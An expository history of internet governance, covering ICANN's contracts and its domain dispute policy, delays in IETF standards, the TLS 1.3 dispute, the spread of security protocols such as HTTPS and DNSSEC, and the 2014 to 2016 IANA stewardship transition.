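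A registrar that left out the required terms could lose access to the registry, and a registry that defied ICANN risked losing its domain. The Commerce Department had to approve each change to the root zone until 2016.

ICANN denied that any of this was regulation. It told Congress that its only power was the consensus it represented, since many root server operators were free to follow a different root. The operators do have that freedom, but it does little to help a shopkeeper who dislikes ICANN's terms. The shopkeeper needs a name that customers everywhere can reach, and hardly anyone can reach a name outside the common root.

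Whoever controls entry to the common root can therefore attach conditions unrelated to coordination, and people will comply with those too. For example, trademark arbitration isn't needed to keep names unique, but registrants accept it because they need a domain name. A body without control of such a list could draft the same contracts, but few people would have a reason to sign them. The comparison with AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI has any equivalent of the root zone.

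ICANN's dealings with country domains show how much its contracts mattered. Domains such as .de and .jp were already in the root zone, and most of their managers had signed no agreement with ICANN. When ICANN tried to collect about $1.5 million a year from them in 2000, many refused, saying they owed it nothing. ICANN could not realistically threaten to remove a whole country's domain from the root zone over an unpaid bill.

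### A dispute over one name

ICANN introduced its trademark procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), in late 1999. In a made-up case under the rules of that time, a bicycle maker that owns the trademark Velorin finds that a stranger has registered velorin.com, has put nothing on the site, and wants $5,000 for the name.

The company chooses one of the arbitration providers that ICANN has approved. There were four in 2000, including WIPO. It pays between $750 and $2,000 for a single arbitrator. In its complaint, the company must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. An offer to sell the name to the trademark's owner for a profit can be evidence of bad faith. So can false contact details, which arbitrators took into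 account in a case over tylenol.org.

The dispute-resolution provider has three days to check the complaint and forward it to the person who registered the domain name, who has 20 days to answer. The 20 days start when the provider sends the notice, even if it never arrives. The provider takes up to five days to appoint the arbitrator, who decides within 14 days from the documents alone, with no hearing or witnesses. The provider then has three days to announce the result. By Froomkin's count, a case normally takes no more than 45 days.

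If the company wins, the registrar waits ten days and then transfers velorin.com to it, unless the stranger files a lawsuit in that time. The registrar's contract with ICANN requires it to make the transfer without a court order, and the stranger agreed to the procedure when buying the name.

Froomkin, who had advised on the drafting and helped to run one of the four providers, thought the procedure favoured trademark owners. The complainant picks the provider, so providers have a reason to please complainants. A registrant who goes away for a month may lose a name without hearing of the case. A complainant who loses can still sue at any time within the ordinary legal limits, while a registrant who loses has ten days to find a lawyer and sue.

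By May 2000 complainants had brought more than 850 cases over some 1,200 names, and the ITU reported that most had ended in a transfer. A biased procedure would be likely to produce that result, but so would a fair one that was cheap enough to attract the obvious cases of cybersquatting first. The unequal deadlines are better evidence for Froomkin's complaint because they are written into the rules.

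### How a policy reaches the board

The UDRP was also the first big test of how ICANN makes policy. In 2000, ICANN had three supporting organisations, for names, addresses and protocols, and each chose three of the 19 directors. The names organisation had seven constituencies, including registrars, internet providers, trademark interests and non-commercial users, and each constituency sent three delegates to a Names Council. An open working group was supposed to draft a policy, the council would judge whether it had consensus support, the public would comment, and the board would accept or reject it.

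The UDRP followed this route only roughly. WIPO wrote a first report at the US government's request, and ICANN referred the subject to a working group. According to Froomkin, the group's chair kept several opponents of compulsory arbitration from voting, and the Names Council offered its own opinions when it should have assessed the consensus. The board then had a small committee, which included Froomkin, advise its staff in private before it adopted the staff's final version.

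ICANN restructured the system in 2002 and made it harder for the board to reject the supporting organisation's policies. If a large enough majority of the council that replaced the names council backs a policy on generic domains, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors find it contrary to the interests of ICANN or its community.

Any national government may join the Governmental Advisory Committee, though only 25 to 30 governments and international bodies were active in it in 2000. Since 2002 the board has had to explain any departure from the committee's advice and try in good faith to find a solution both sides can accept. If they find none, the board's decision stands. Since 2016 the board has also needed at least 60% of its votes to reject advice on which the governments agree.

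### Froomkin's legal objection

Froomkin mainly criticized the US government. A federal agency making a rule normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the rule in court if challenged. The Commerce Department had abandoned its own regulation, and within 18 months ICANN had used contracts to impose much of what the department wanted.

Froomkin argued that this was illegal whether or not the department directed ICANN. If it did, the UDRP was a government rule, and the department had skipped the steps that the Administrative Procedure Act requires. If ICANN made its own decisions, the department had given public power to a private group, a practice the Supreme Court had ruled unconstitutional in a 1936 case about the coal industry. Congress had never passed a law authorising either arrangement.

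ICANN defended itself by saying that it only coordinated technical matters. Esther Dyson, its first chair, wrote that it "governs the plumbing, not the people". American courts allow private bodies to set technical standards, and Froomkin agreed that assigning protocol numbers was work of that kind. But ICANN also took on questions that engineering cannot settle. The UDRP altered the legal position of everyone who held a name in .com, .org or .net, and ICANN was preparing to choose new top-level domains partly for their social value, from applicants who each paid a non-refundable $50,000.

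The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in July 2000 that the government had broken no law in setting up ICANN and had authority to sign the contracts. Froomkin thought the office was probably right on those points but had left out how the department used the contracts afterwards. The constitutional half of Froomkin's argument was harder to rely on. Froomkin acknowledged that the Supreme Court seemed not to have considered a delegation to a private group since the 1930s, and that such cases usually concerned a statute, whereas no statute delegated power to ICANN.

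The worry about accountability doesn't depend on the law. A company answers to shareholders and competitors, and most charities answer to members or donors. ICANN had no shareholders or competitors, and much of its money was to come from businesses that needed its approval. Only the Commerce Department could discipline ICANN, and the department wanted it to look like a success. Froomkin was more concerned because the department's general counsel had already recommended ICANN as a model for regulating other matters online.

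### The election of 2000

Public elections might have supplied some of the missing accountability. The White Paper required a board that represented ordinary users as well as industry, and ICANN's plans included nine directors to represent the public. ICANN first tried to avoid direct elections, then agreed under pressure to hold them for five of the nine seats. More than 158,000 people signed up to vote, on a computer system built for 10,000. ICANN changed its bylaws to state that these "members" were not members under California law, a status that would have let them challenge its conduct in court.

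The voters chose five directors in October 2000, in the only direct election ICANN has held. North American voters elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN. In 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment in private governance a failure and asked governments to help. The reforms that followed ended direct elections but did not put governments in charge. Since then, a nominating committee made up mostly of delegates from ICANN's constituent groups has filled some of the board's seats.

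This decision responded to a real difficulty, since nobody could say who belonged to the worldwide electorate, and a company or a government could have enrolled voters by the thousand. The IETF, which has no electorate either, chooses its nominating committee by lot. ICANN's nominating committee protects the board from a packed vote, but gives most of the say to groups that were already inside ICANN.

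### The UN summits of 2003 and 2005

Other governments objected more to ICANN's location than to its elections. The United States supervised a body they all depended on, and its courts could rule against their citizens. Under a 1999 US law, an American court could decide who owned a .com name even if the holder lived abroad, because the registry was in the United States.

They took the complaint to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Many states argued that public policy for the internet was a matter for sovereign governments alone, and some wanted the UN or the ITU to take over ICANN's role. The states could not resolve this in Geneva and passed it to a working group. In Tunis they agreed on a text that recognised their authority over public policy but left the technical and day-to-day running of the internet to the private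 sector.

The Tunis summit also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society talk as equals but make no binding decisions. The summit left ICANN's functions and the US government's contracts in place. The other governments were in the majority, but a UN declaration could not by itself move the root zone away from a US contractor, and the US government was unwilling to give it up.

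### The argument over "multistakeholder"

ICANN's defenders also got the word "multistakeholder", which they now use for its model, through the summit. Milton Mueller, who has written a history of ICANN's relations with the US government, said in a keynote that nobody used the word when ICANN and the regional address registries were founded (Internet Governance Project, 2024). The founders talked about privatisation and had in mind an internet community that would govern itself through private contracts. By his account, the word came from UN conferences of the 1990s, and the internet's institutions adopted it between 2002 and 2005 because it sounded acceptable to governments.

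Mueller thinks the word did damage. The founders had meant to take decisions away from states, but the word means only that everyone can take part, which obscures who decides. It also implies that all the participants have reason to cooperate, when many do not.

Alexander Klimburg, a specialist in cyber policy, replied in CircleID's *The Internet's Two Bodies* that the idea was older and more respectable than Mueller suggested. Organisers of international development and environmental projects had used the term throughout the 1990s, and the Green and White Papers referred repeatedly to "stakeholders". Klimburg also doubted that the early ICANN had much autonomy to lose, given the Commerce Department's power over it. He thought the split agreed in Tunis had protected the technical bodies by giving governments something else to lead.

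The White Paper's wording supports Mueller on the main point. The White Paper does mention stakeholders, but those who were to form the new corporation were "private sector Internet stakeholders", and the US government wanted other governments, acting as sovereigns, to have no part in management. Klimburg is right about autonomy, however, and Mueller concedes that American control departed greatly from the intended model.

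Auerbach, the director whom North Americans had elected in 2000, rejected the idea itself in a comment below Klimburg's article. He wrote that people with a stake in a decision are good sources of information, but that giving stakeholder groups the power to decide had let ICANN be captured by the businesses it regulates. ICANN's first structure gives this charge some support. A company could belong to up to four of the seven constituencies for domain names, while an individual who owned a name could not vote in any of them.

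## Slow agreement and slow adoption of internet standards, 1993 to 2026

Auerbach charged that businesses had captured ICANN. A milder charge is that commercial interests slow down any body that needs consensus. This is easier to test on the IETF, which keeps its drafts and most of its email in public archives. After the IETF agrees on a standard, companies and network operators decide for themselves whether to install it, and they have sometimes taken decades.

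### Commercial rivalry and delay

The share of IETF participants who worked in the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001, and standards took longer to finish over the same period. In *Standard Setting Committees*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012, Simcoe (2010) asked whether the growing commercial involvement caused the slowdown.

Simcoe, an economist, begins with a model of a committee in which each member sponsors a technology. The designs improve over time, so some delay is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive when the winner stands to gain more than the losers and can't compensate them efficiently. In the earlier example of rival formats, a match was worth 4 to the format's inventor and 2 to the other firm. If the inventor could pay the other firm 1, both would have 3 and little reason to argue. But standards bodies discourage cash payments,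 partly because they fear antitrust law, so the inventor has to offer something less efficient, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. If that takes 1 from the inventor but gives the other firm only 0.5, they end up with 3 and 2.5, and the other firm still has some reason to hold out for its own format.

To test the model, Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, Simcoe calculated what share of the email domains that had appeared on the group's mailing list over the previous year ended in .com or .net. The paper calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

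A group full of company engineers might be slow because its members are rivals, or because the problems companies care about are technically difficult. Simcoe separated the two explanations by comparing standards with the IETF's Informational and Experimental RFCs. These RFCs go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but they carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Technical difficulty should therefore delay both equally, while rivalry should delay only the standards.

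Compared with these other documents, a standard took 7.8 days longer for each additional percentage point of commercial participation. Commercial participation rose by 30 points over the period, which corresponds to 234 extra days, or nearly eight months. The average standard in the sample took 774 days in total.

The eight-month estimate depends a good deal on the comparison. In the same calculation, the documents that weren't standards got about 3.3 days faster with each extra point, so the standards slowed by only about 4.5 days. When Simcoe looked at standards alone, he found a slowdown of 4.2 days per point, or roughly four months over the whole period. Another method, which allowed for the possibility that authors had moved contested proposals off the standards track, gave 12.3 days per point, or about a year, with a much wider margin of error. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain,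 but every estimate has the same sign.

The differences in delay between subjects are also consistent with rivalry as a cause. The delay was greatest for protocols close to the user, where companies were building new products, and close to zero in some other areas. One working group on instant messaging received competing proposals from Microsoft and AOL while the two companies were fighting over that market.

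Simcoe did not try to determine whether the delay hurt users. Groups that argue for longer may choose better designs, and an earlier version of the paper found that slower standards attracted more citations. Those standards could have been better, or people may just argue longer about important ones.

### Longer waits and a small core

The wait has grown since. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days for RFCs published in 2001 to 1,170 days, more than three years, for those published in 2020. These figures don't continue Simcoe's series, because they cover all types of RFC and measure the time to publication, while Simcoe measured the time to the final draft.

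RFCs had not become longer, so length can't explain the change. They did contain more requirements per page and refer to more earlier documents, but neither correlated strongly with the time taken, whereas the number of revisions did. Authors were also corresponding with more people. In 2000, 5.5% of them exchanged emails with more than 25 others during the year, and by 2015 almost a quarter did. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that this discussion may account for the delay, but they don't establish that it does.

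Huston's *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (2024) reports that the IETF's repository held 2,185 current drafts in February 2024, which had been there for an average of 825 days. Working groups adopt only about a fifth of drafts, and about three-quarters of those become RFCs. The community may also be shrinking. Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026) combined the IETF's records with those of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, and found that the total numbers of participants and documents fell over the two decades to 2023.

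Another worry is that a few people and companies do most of the work. In *The Web We Weave* (2022), Khare, Karan and colleagues mapped who replied to whom on the IETF's mailing lists. They counted a participant as influential if the shortest chain of correspondence between other people often ran through that person. The most influential tenth of participants sent about 44% of the emails. This group also wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts each year from 2010 to 2019.

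Working groups were more likely to adopt a draft if its authors were well connected in the email correspondence, although being central there isn't the same as getting one's way. Of new working group chairs, 87.5% had been in the top fifth for centrality the year before. Favouritism could explain these results, but so could experience, because people who have spent ten years on a subject probably write better drafts. The email data can't separate these two explanations.

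RFC authorship is also concentrated by employer. The ten organisations with the most authors accounted for 25.6% of RFC authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. Cisco, a network equipment maker, employed about 12% of authors in 2020. The IETF limits how many seats one employer can have on its nominating committee, but not how many draft authors can come from one employer.

In other respects the IETF has opened up. North America's share of authors fell from 75% to 44% over the same years, with Europe and Asia gaining most of the difference, while Africa and South America had about half a percent each. The correspondence also came to depend less on its most influential participants. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5% would have more than halved the largest connected group. By 2015–2019, the same effect would have required removing about 15%.

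### The people who stop arguing

Corinne Cath, an anthropologist, followed human-rights advocates in the IETF from 2017 to 2020 and interviewed 65 people about what taking part was like. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, but in a talk to network operators, Cath (2021) argued that people had confused open procedures with a culture that newcomers could enter. One interviewee described reaching the point where "enough is enough" and said women got plenty of bad treatment in their personal lives without having it at work too. In an essay for HackCurio, a website about hacker culture, Cath described the IETF's reputation for running on "loud men talking loudly".

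Cath's later work criticises confrontational working practices that shut out non-profit organisations, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a comparison of internet protocols with those for AI agents. In a 2026 chapter, Cath argues that this culture affects both what people can build and who benefits from it. This matters more as the European Union relies more on standards bodies to achieve its regulatory aims.

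This is unfair, and it is also a practical problem for the IETF. A chair judging rough consensus can't weigh an objection from someone who left two years ago, so a working group may reach an honest consensus that includes only the people who could tolerate the argument.

Interviews can show how people experience a barrier, but they are a poor way to count the people it turned away and can't establish that any particular standard would have come out differently. Simcoe's data offer some indirect support, since the extra wait for standards was about five months longer when the authors included someone from a university or non-profit. Simcoe's own explanation was that such authors have no patents or other business to trade for agreement. Among documents from the same working group, the difference was only about three months and could have been due to chance.

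### The dispute over TLS 1.3

The IETF sometimes refuses what large companies ask for. One of the best-known refusals concerned Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Many servers using older versions used one long-term private key to recover the session key of every connection. A bank could put a copy of that key on monitoring equipment in its data centre, which could then decrypt the traffic and look for fraud, malware or faults. A thief or an intelligence agency that obtained the key could decrypt the traffic too, even if it had been recorded years before.

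The working group designing TLS 1.3 removed an older method of setting up encryption, which let anyone holding a server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic. In an ordinary web connection, the two ends now create temporary keys for each session and then discard them, so a stolen long-term key doesn't expose old conversations. In September 2016, when the design was well advanced, a trade group for large American financial companies asked the working group to keep the old method. Its members had built the monitoring that regulators expected of them around it.

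Several compromises followed. One had a company's servers reuse a key meant to be temporary and share it with the monitoring equipment. Another, from Russ Housley and Ralph Droms, would have let a server pass the session's secrets to a third party only if the user's software had agreed. Opponents answered that a company already controls its own servers and can inspect the data there, before encryption or after decryption. They also feared that governments would demand any mechanism the IETF built for banks, and that users would have to consent or lose access. The IETF had taken the position in 2014 that pervasive monitoring is an attack its protocols should resist.

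At a March 2018 meeting in London, the working group discussed the Housley and Droms proposal, and the chairs found no consensus to adopt it. The IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without any such mechanism. Within months ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, issued a variant with reusable keys for companies that wanted one. The IETF objected to the variant's name, Enterprise TLS, and ETSI changed it.

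The banks lost despite having a legitimate need and plenty of money, partly because they arrived late. Once the group had removed the old method, the banks needed a consensus to put something back, while their opponents only had to prevent one. The consensus rule favours whatever is already in the text. Here it protected privacy, but it would also protect a weak standard from people who wanted to strengthen it. The IETF could keep the mechanism out of its own document, but it could not stop the banks from using it in their data centres.

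### The Morris worm and the response teams

TLS exists because the internet's original protocols had almost no security. Their designers worked on a small network of universities and laboratories, where most users could trust one another and few imagined the public would connect. Cornell University's commission on the 1988 worm still thought that scholars shouldn't have to "build walls as high as the sky" to keep some privacy. It added that such walls would probably fail because the scholars knew how to get past them.

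In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It guessed passwords, exploited faults in common software, and used settings that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. It also kept reinfecting the same machines until the copies overwhelmed them. The worm disabled about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet.

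The protocols themselves had faults too. At about the same time, the computer scientist Steve Bellovin pointed out that the Internet Protocol carries a sender's address but has no way to check it. An attacker could pretend to be a machine the target trusted and sometimes run commands on the target without a password.

Responses to attacks changed fastest after the worm. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. Komaitis stresses that the new centre did not become a global security authority. Other networks, companies and countries set up their own teams, and in 1990 the teams created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information across borders. To join, a team needs sponsors among the existing members. By 2025 FIRST had more than 700 member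 teams in over 100 countries, none of them required by a treaty.

Response teams are probably the best example of the decentralised model working in security, and incentives help explain why. A company that sets up a team gets some protection at once, even if no one else has one. Warnings are easy to share, and a team that shares them can expect others in return. Government money still mattered at the start, and the number of teams doesn't show how well they do the job. Worms and viruses such as Code Red in 2001 and Mydoom in 2004 continued to cause very expensive damage.

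### Who pays for a better protocol

Repairing the protocols was much slower, because the person who pays for an upgrade is often not the person who benefits. The table shows four cases. The dates and most of the adoption figures come from Bucknall and colleagues, who checked the figures for IPv6 and DNSSEC in 2026. Google reported the HTTPS figure for its Chrome browser in October 2025. The share of users who check DNSSEC signatures is rounded from measurements by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry.

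| Standard | Year | What it fixes | Who pays | Who benefits | Latest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | 1998 | The shortage of internet addresses | Network operators | Networks that need new addresses | About 50% of users |
| HTTPS | 2000 | Strangers reading or altering web traffic | Website owners | Mostly their visitors | 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Forged answers to domain name lookups | Domain holders who sign, resolver operators who check | Users, if both have paid | Under 10% of domains signed; about a third of users have resolvers that check |
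| RPKI | 2012 | Networks announcing addresses that belong to others | Address holders who sign, networks that check | Address holders and people trying to reach them | About half of routes covered by signatures |

The IETF chose IPv6 as the successor to the old Internet Protocol in 1994, mainly to increase the supply of addresses, with security as a secondary concern. A computer with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so operators that adopt IPv6 have to keep paying to run the old protocol too. Meanwhile, many households and offices were able to share a single old address among all their devices, which made the shortage easier to live with. After 28 years, IPv6 reaches about half of users.

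DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) adds digital signatures to the lookup system. The holder of a domain signs its records, and a resolver can check the signature through a chain that leads up to the root zone. A lookup is protected only if the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks signatures, so a bank that signs its domain protects only some of its customers. If 5% of domains were signed and a third of users had resolvers that check, and the two were unrelated, fewer than 2% of the possible pairings of a user with a domain would be protected. The bank also takes on a new risk, because a mistake with its keys can make its website unreachable for the customers whose resolvers check signatures.

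More users have resolvers that check signatures than one would expect from the number of signed domains, because a few large operators, such as Google with its public resolver, can turn on checking for millions of people. Signing requires a separate decision for each domain, though financial incentives help. The registry for the Netherlands' .nl domain gave registrars a discount for signed names, and more than half of .nl names are now signed.

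Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) helps networks check routing announcements, which state the addresses a network can reach. Networks traditionally accepted these announcements on trust. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own, and other networks passed the announcement on. YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours. With RPKI, the holder of an address block signs a statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the statement.

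The table's figure for RPKI counts signatures but not rejections of false announcements, so it overstates the protection, as a count of signed domains would. RPKI has one advantage over DNSSEC, which is that a large carrier that rejects false announcements also protects the smaller networks that connect through it. Several of the largest carriers began to do this around 2019 and 2020. However, a network can still give the right origin for an address block and falsify the rest of the route.

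### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS is ordinary web traffic (HTTP) encrypted with TLS. Netscape developed the encryption protocol in the mid-1990s. The IETF took it over, renamed it TLS in 1999, and published its document on HTTPS in 2000. Online shops adopted HTTPS because the payment card industry required it, but most other websites did not adopt it. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not offer HTTPS.

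Website owners bore the expense and work of adopting HTTPS. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority confirms that the site controls its domain name. Certificates cost money and expired regularly, and researchers found that even skilled people struggled to install them. A visitor to a local newspaper's site might want privacy, but the newspaper gained almost nothing by providing it, and its unencrypted site already worked.

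Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes for the spread of HTTPS. First, in late 2015 a non-profit certificate authority called Let's Encrypt began offering the public free certificates. A website's server runs a program that proves control of the domain, for example by placing a file where Let's Encrypt can find it, and then installs and renews the certificate. Second, the US government required all federal websites to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. Third, browser makers started warning people about unencrypted pages. Chrome first did so in 2017 for pages that collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it began labeling every HTTP page "Not secure".

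Free certificates removed most of the cost of HTTPS, and the warnings gave owners of insecure sites a reason to switch, because they could frighten visitors. The federal order directly affected only a small part of the web. All three came within about three years, and publicity about government surveillance after 2013 was pushing the same way, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. It seems clear that another IETF document would not have been enough, because the technical work had been finished for 15 years. Adoption still needed someone to fund cheap HTTPS and someone with the power to discredit HTTP. A handful of browser companies had that power because of their market share, and they did not need the IETF's consensus to use it.

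No treaty-run internet exists to show whether governments would have done all this faster. ISO says its standards usually take about three years to develop, close to the IETF's median in 2020, although the two bodies start counting at different points. A treaty could have required countries to adopt IPv6 or DNSSEC, but operators would still have had to replace equipment and retrain staff, and some governments might have preferred an internet that was easier to monitor.

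The US government's order to buy OSI products failed to establish OSI, whose products often didn't work together. Its later order to use HTTPS succeeded. By 2016 an agency could get a free certificate, and every browser already supported the protocol. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that a mandate works better once a cheap and tested product exists.

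## How the United States gave up oversight of the IANA functions, 2013 to 2016

The US government's contracts with ICANN affected every country because they covered the IANA functions and therefore the root zone, whereas its orders about OSI and HTTPS applied only to its own agencies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, signed the first contract in 2000 and others in 2001, 2003 and 2006. It awarded the last one in 2012 after an open competition. ICANN did the work at no cost to the government.

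### What the oversight consisted of

Under the contract, when the manager of Kenya's .ke domain wanted to change one of the servers that the root zone listed for it, ICANN processed the request. NTIA then verified that ICANN had followed its own procedures and authorised Verisign, which maintained the root zone file, to make the change. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes this role as "limited and clerical in nature". NTIA had no discretion over the requests and played no part in assigning addresses or protocol parameters.

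The IANA contract mattered because it let NTIA influence ICANN without ever refusing a request. The contract had an end date, and NTIA could offer the next one to another organization. Without the IANA functions, ICANN would have lost most of its power over the companies that needed a place in the root zone.

A separate 2009 agreement, the Affirmation of Commitments, required ICANN to undergo regular reviews of subjects such as its accountability and the security of the domain name system. The review teams included representatives of other governments, companies and civil society, but only the United States and ICANN had signed the agreement.

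Mueller (2015) called the IANA functions one of the internet's few central points of control, which the wrong party could use to interfere with services. Other governments had to trust the United States never to use its position that way.

### Snowden, Montevideo and São Paulo

That trust became harder to ask for in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet communications around the world on a huge scale. The NSA did not need the IANA contract to do this. As one reader commented below an Internet Governance Project article, it tapped cables directly and could continue whoever supervised ICANN. But the United States had justified its special role partly by presenting itself as a guardian of the open internet, and the disclosures damaged that argument.

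On 7 October 2013, the heads of ten organisations issued a joint statement after a meeting in Montevideo, Uruguay. The organisations included ICANN, the IETF, the Internet Architecture Board, the Internet Society and all five regional address registries. The *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013) expresses strong concern that surveillance had undermined users' trust, and warns against splitting the internet along national lines. It also calls for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", so that all stakeholders, including all governments, could take part on an equal footing.

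The statement did not name the United States or propose a new overseer. Paul Wilson, who signed it as head of the Asia-Pacific registry, later explained on CircleID that the Internet Society had called the meeting to discuss current technical issues. Milton Mueller thought the result was much more dramatic. He wrote in the Internet Governance Project's *The Core Internet Institutions Abandon the US Government* (2013) that these institutions, the US government's own children, had abandoned it and that it had lost the initiative "irretrievably". People at the meeting told him they had in mind some new form of multistakeholder oversight but had no detailed plan.

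Two days after the statement, ICANN's president, Fadi Chehadé, met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, who had fiercely criticised the NSA's spying. According to Mueller and Wagner, Rousseff then announced on Twitter that Brazil would host an international summit of governments, industry, civil society and academics. ICANN, a US government contractor, had thus helped Rousseff organise a meeting about the future of internet governance.

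The meeting, called NETmundial, took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. Participants were supposed to agree on principles and a roadmap for reform. *NETmundial* (2014), an article written shortly beforehand, described the meeting's aim of undermining US predominance as "very thinly veiled". The participants produced a non-binding statement, but by then the United States had announced that it would give up the contract.

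### NTIA's conditions

On 14 March 2014, NTIA asked ICANN to bring together interested parties from around the world to plan a replacement for NTIA's role. It said the plan must have broad community support and meet four principles: support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who used the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA also said it would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation.

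The four principles allowed many different plans, but the refusal ruled out the ITU and any new treaty body, options that some governments had wanted since the UN summits of 2003 and 2005. The refusal also helped NTIA in Washington, where both houses of Congress had unanimously endorsed the multistakeholder model in 2012. In early reactions collected by ICANN (2014), one member of Congress insisted that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to a government. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) reported that the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, nevertheless welcomed the announcement.

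NTIA's choice of ICANN to run the process created a conflict of interest, since the plan would free ICANN from its overseer. Mueller observed at the time that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy, and that others in the internet community would have to keep it in check. Many participants agreed and insisted on settling who would discipline ICANN's board before the government gave up oversight. That question took longer to resolve than the plan for the IANA functions.

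### Three plans and a parallel negotiation

A coordination group of 30 people, chosen by 13 communities, formed in July 2014. In September, instead of writing the plan itself, it asked for separate proposals from the three communities that used the IANA functions, one each for names, numbers and protocol parameters. The proposals were due on 15 January 2015.

The numbers and protocol communities had the easier job because each already had an organisation outside ICANN to represent it. The five regional registries could sign a contract with ICANN for the supply of addresses and replace ICANN if it did the work badly. The IETF had worked under an agreement with ICANN since 2000 and was satisfied with it. It mainly asked ICANN to acknowledge that the protocol parameter lists were in the public domain and that ICANN would cooperate if the IETF ever moved them to another operator.

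Domain names were harder because ICANN's own supporting organisations make policy for names and ICANN also ran the service, so there was no independent customer to take the government's place in the contract. The names group, which had 152 participants, did not finish until June 2015. It proposed that ICANN move the IANA staff and their work into a new subsidiary and sign a contract with it.

| Function | Who contracts for the service | Who checks the work | Who can choose a new operator |
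|---|---|---|---|
| Names | ICANN, with its subsidiary | A committee of customers, and periodic reviews | ICANN's board, on a recommendation that starts with a review |
| Numbers | The five regional registries, with ICANN | A committee with members from each region | The five registries |
| Protocol parameters | The IETF, with ICANN | The IETF and the Internet Architecture Board | The IETF |

The names group also proposed to drop NTIA's check on each change to the root zone, because it thought the check added little to security. The Kenyan manager's request would then go straight from the IANA staff to Verisign. ICANN's board would still have to approve any major change to how the root zone was run, on the advice of a standing committee of experts and interested parties. The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group noted in its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* (2015) that ICANN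 and Verisign would also need an agreement with each other, since each had previously dealt with NTIA.

The coordination group finished combining the three plans on 29 October 2015, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. It could not submit them yet because the names plan depended on a second group, which was still negotiating new limits on ICANN's board. NTIA had meanwhile extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. ICANN delivered the full package on 10 March 2016, its board adopted the necessary bylaws on 27 May, and NTIA announced in June that the package met its conditions.

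By NTIA's count, participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on the proposal, roughly 13 years of full-time work for one person. They had held over 600 meetings and calls and exchanged more than 33,000 messages on mailing lists. The transition had cost ICANN $32 million by the end of 2016, according to ICANN figures reported in *ICANN's divorce from the US cost $32 million* (Murphy, 2017). Of this, $15 million went to lawyers and $8.3 million to other outside services, including lobbying, public relations and translation. The daily work of the IANA staff was supposed to stay the same, so nearly all this effort went into deciding who would supervise it.

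### Public Technical Identifiers and the right to leave

The subsidiary, called Post-Transition IANA in the plans, is now Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). A Customer Standing Committee monitors whether PTI meets agreed standards, such as those for handling requests promptly. ICANN's board must convene a wider review of the naming work at least every five years. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* dates the first review to September 2018.

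Although ICANN controls PTI, a written contract between the two specifies what the service must provide. Because PTI is a separate company, the work is also easier to remove from ICANN. If PTI performs badly and other remedies fail, a review can recommend a separation process that could end with another operator taking over. ICANN's board can reject the recommendation, but ICANN's community can then force the board to reconsider.

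The coordination group thought accountability for the IANA functions rested mostly on each community's right to choose a new operator. This right was the most important of NTIA's old powers, which the plan divided among the service's users. The IETF and the regional registries can use the right directly because they have their own agreements with ICANN. The names community has to work through ICANN's procedures, so it needed a way to overrule ICANN's board.

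### The Empowered Community

The accountability group's answer was a legal entity called the Empowered Community. It is a non-profit association under California law, but it has no staff, directors or property and can do only what ICANN's bylaws allow. Its five members already existed as parts of ICANN:

- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, which makes policy for domains such as .com;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for domains such as .ke;
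- the Address Supporting Organization, which represents the regional registries;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for ordinary users;
- the Governmental Advisory Committee.

Each member has one voice, however many people or governments it includes. ICANN's two technical advisory committees, on security and on the root servers, are not members.

The Empowered Community formally appoints 15 of ICANN's 16 voting directors, but must appoint whomever other bodies nominate. The nominating committee picks eight, each of the three supporting organisations picks two, and the At-Large community picks one. The sixteenth director is ICANN's president. The Empowered Community's more important powers let it act against the board.

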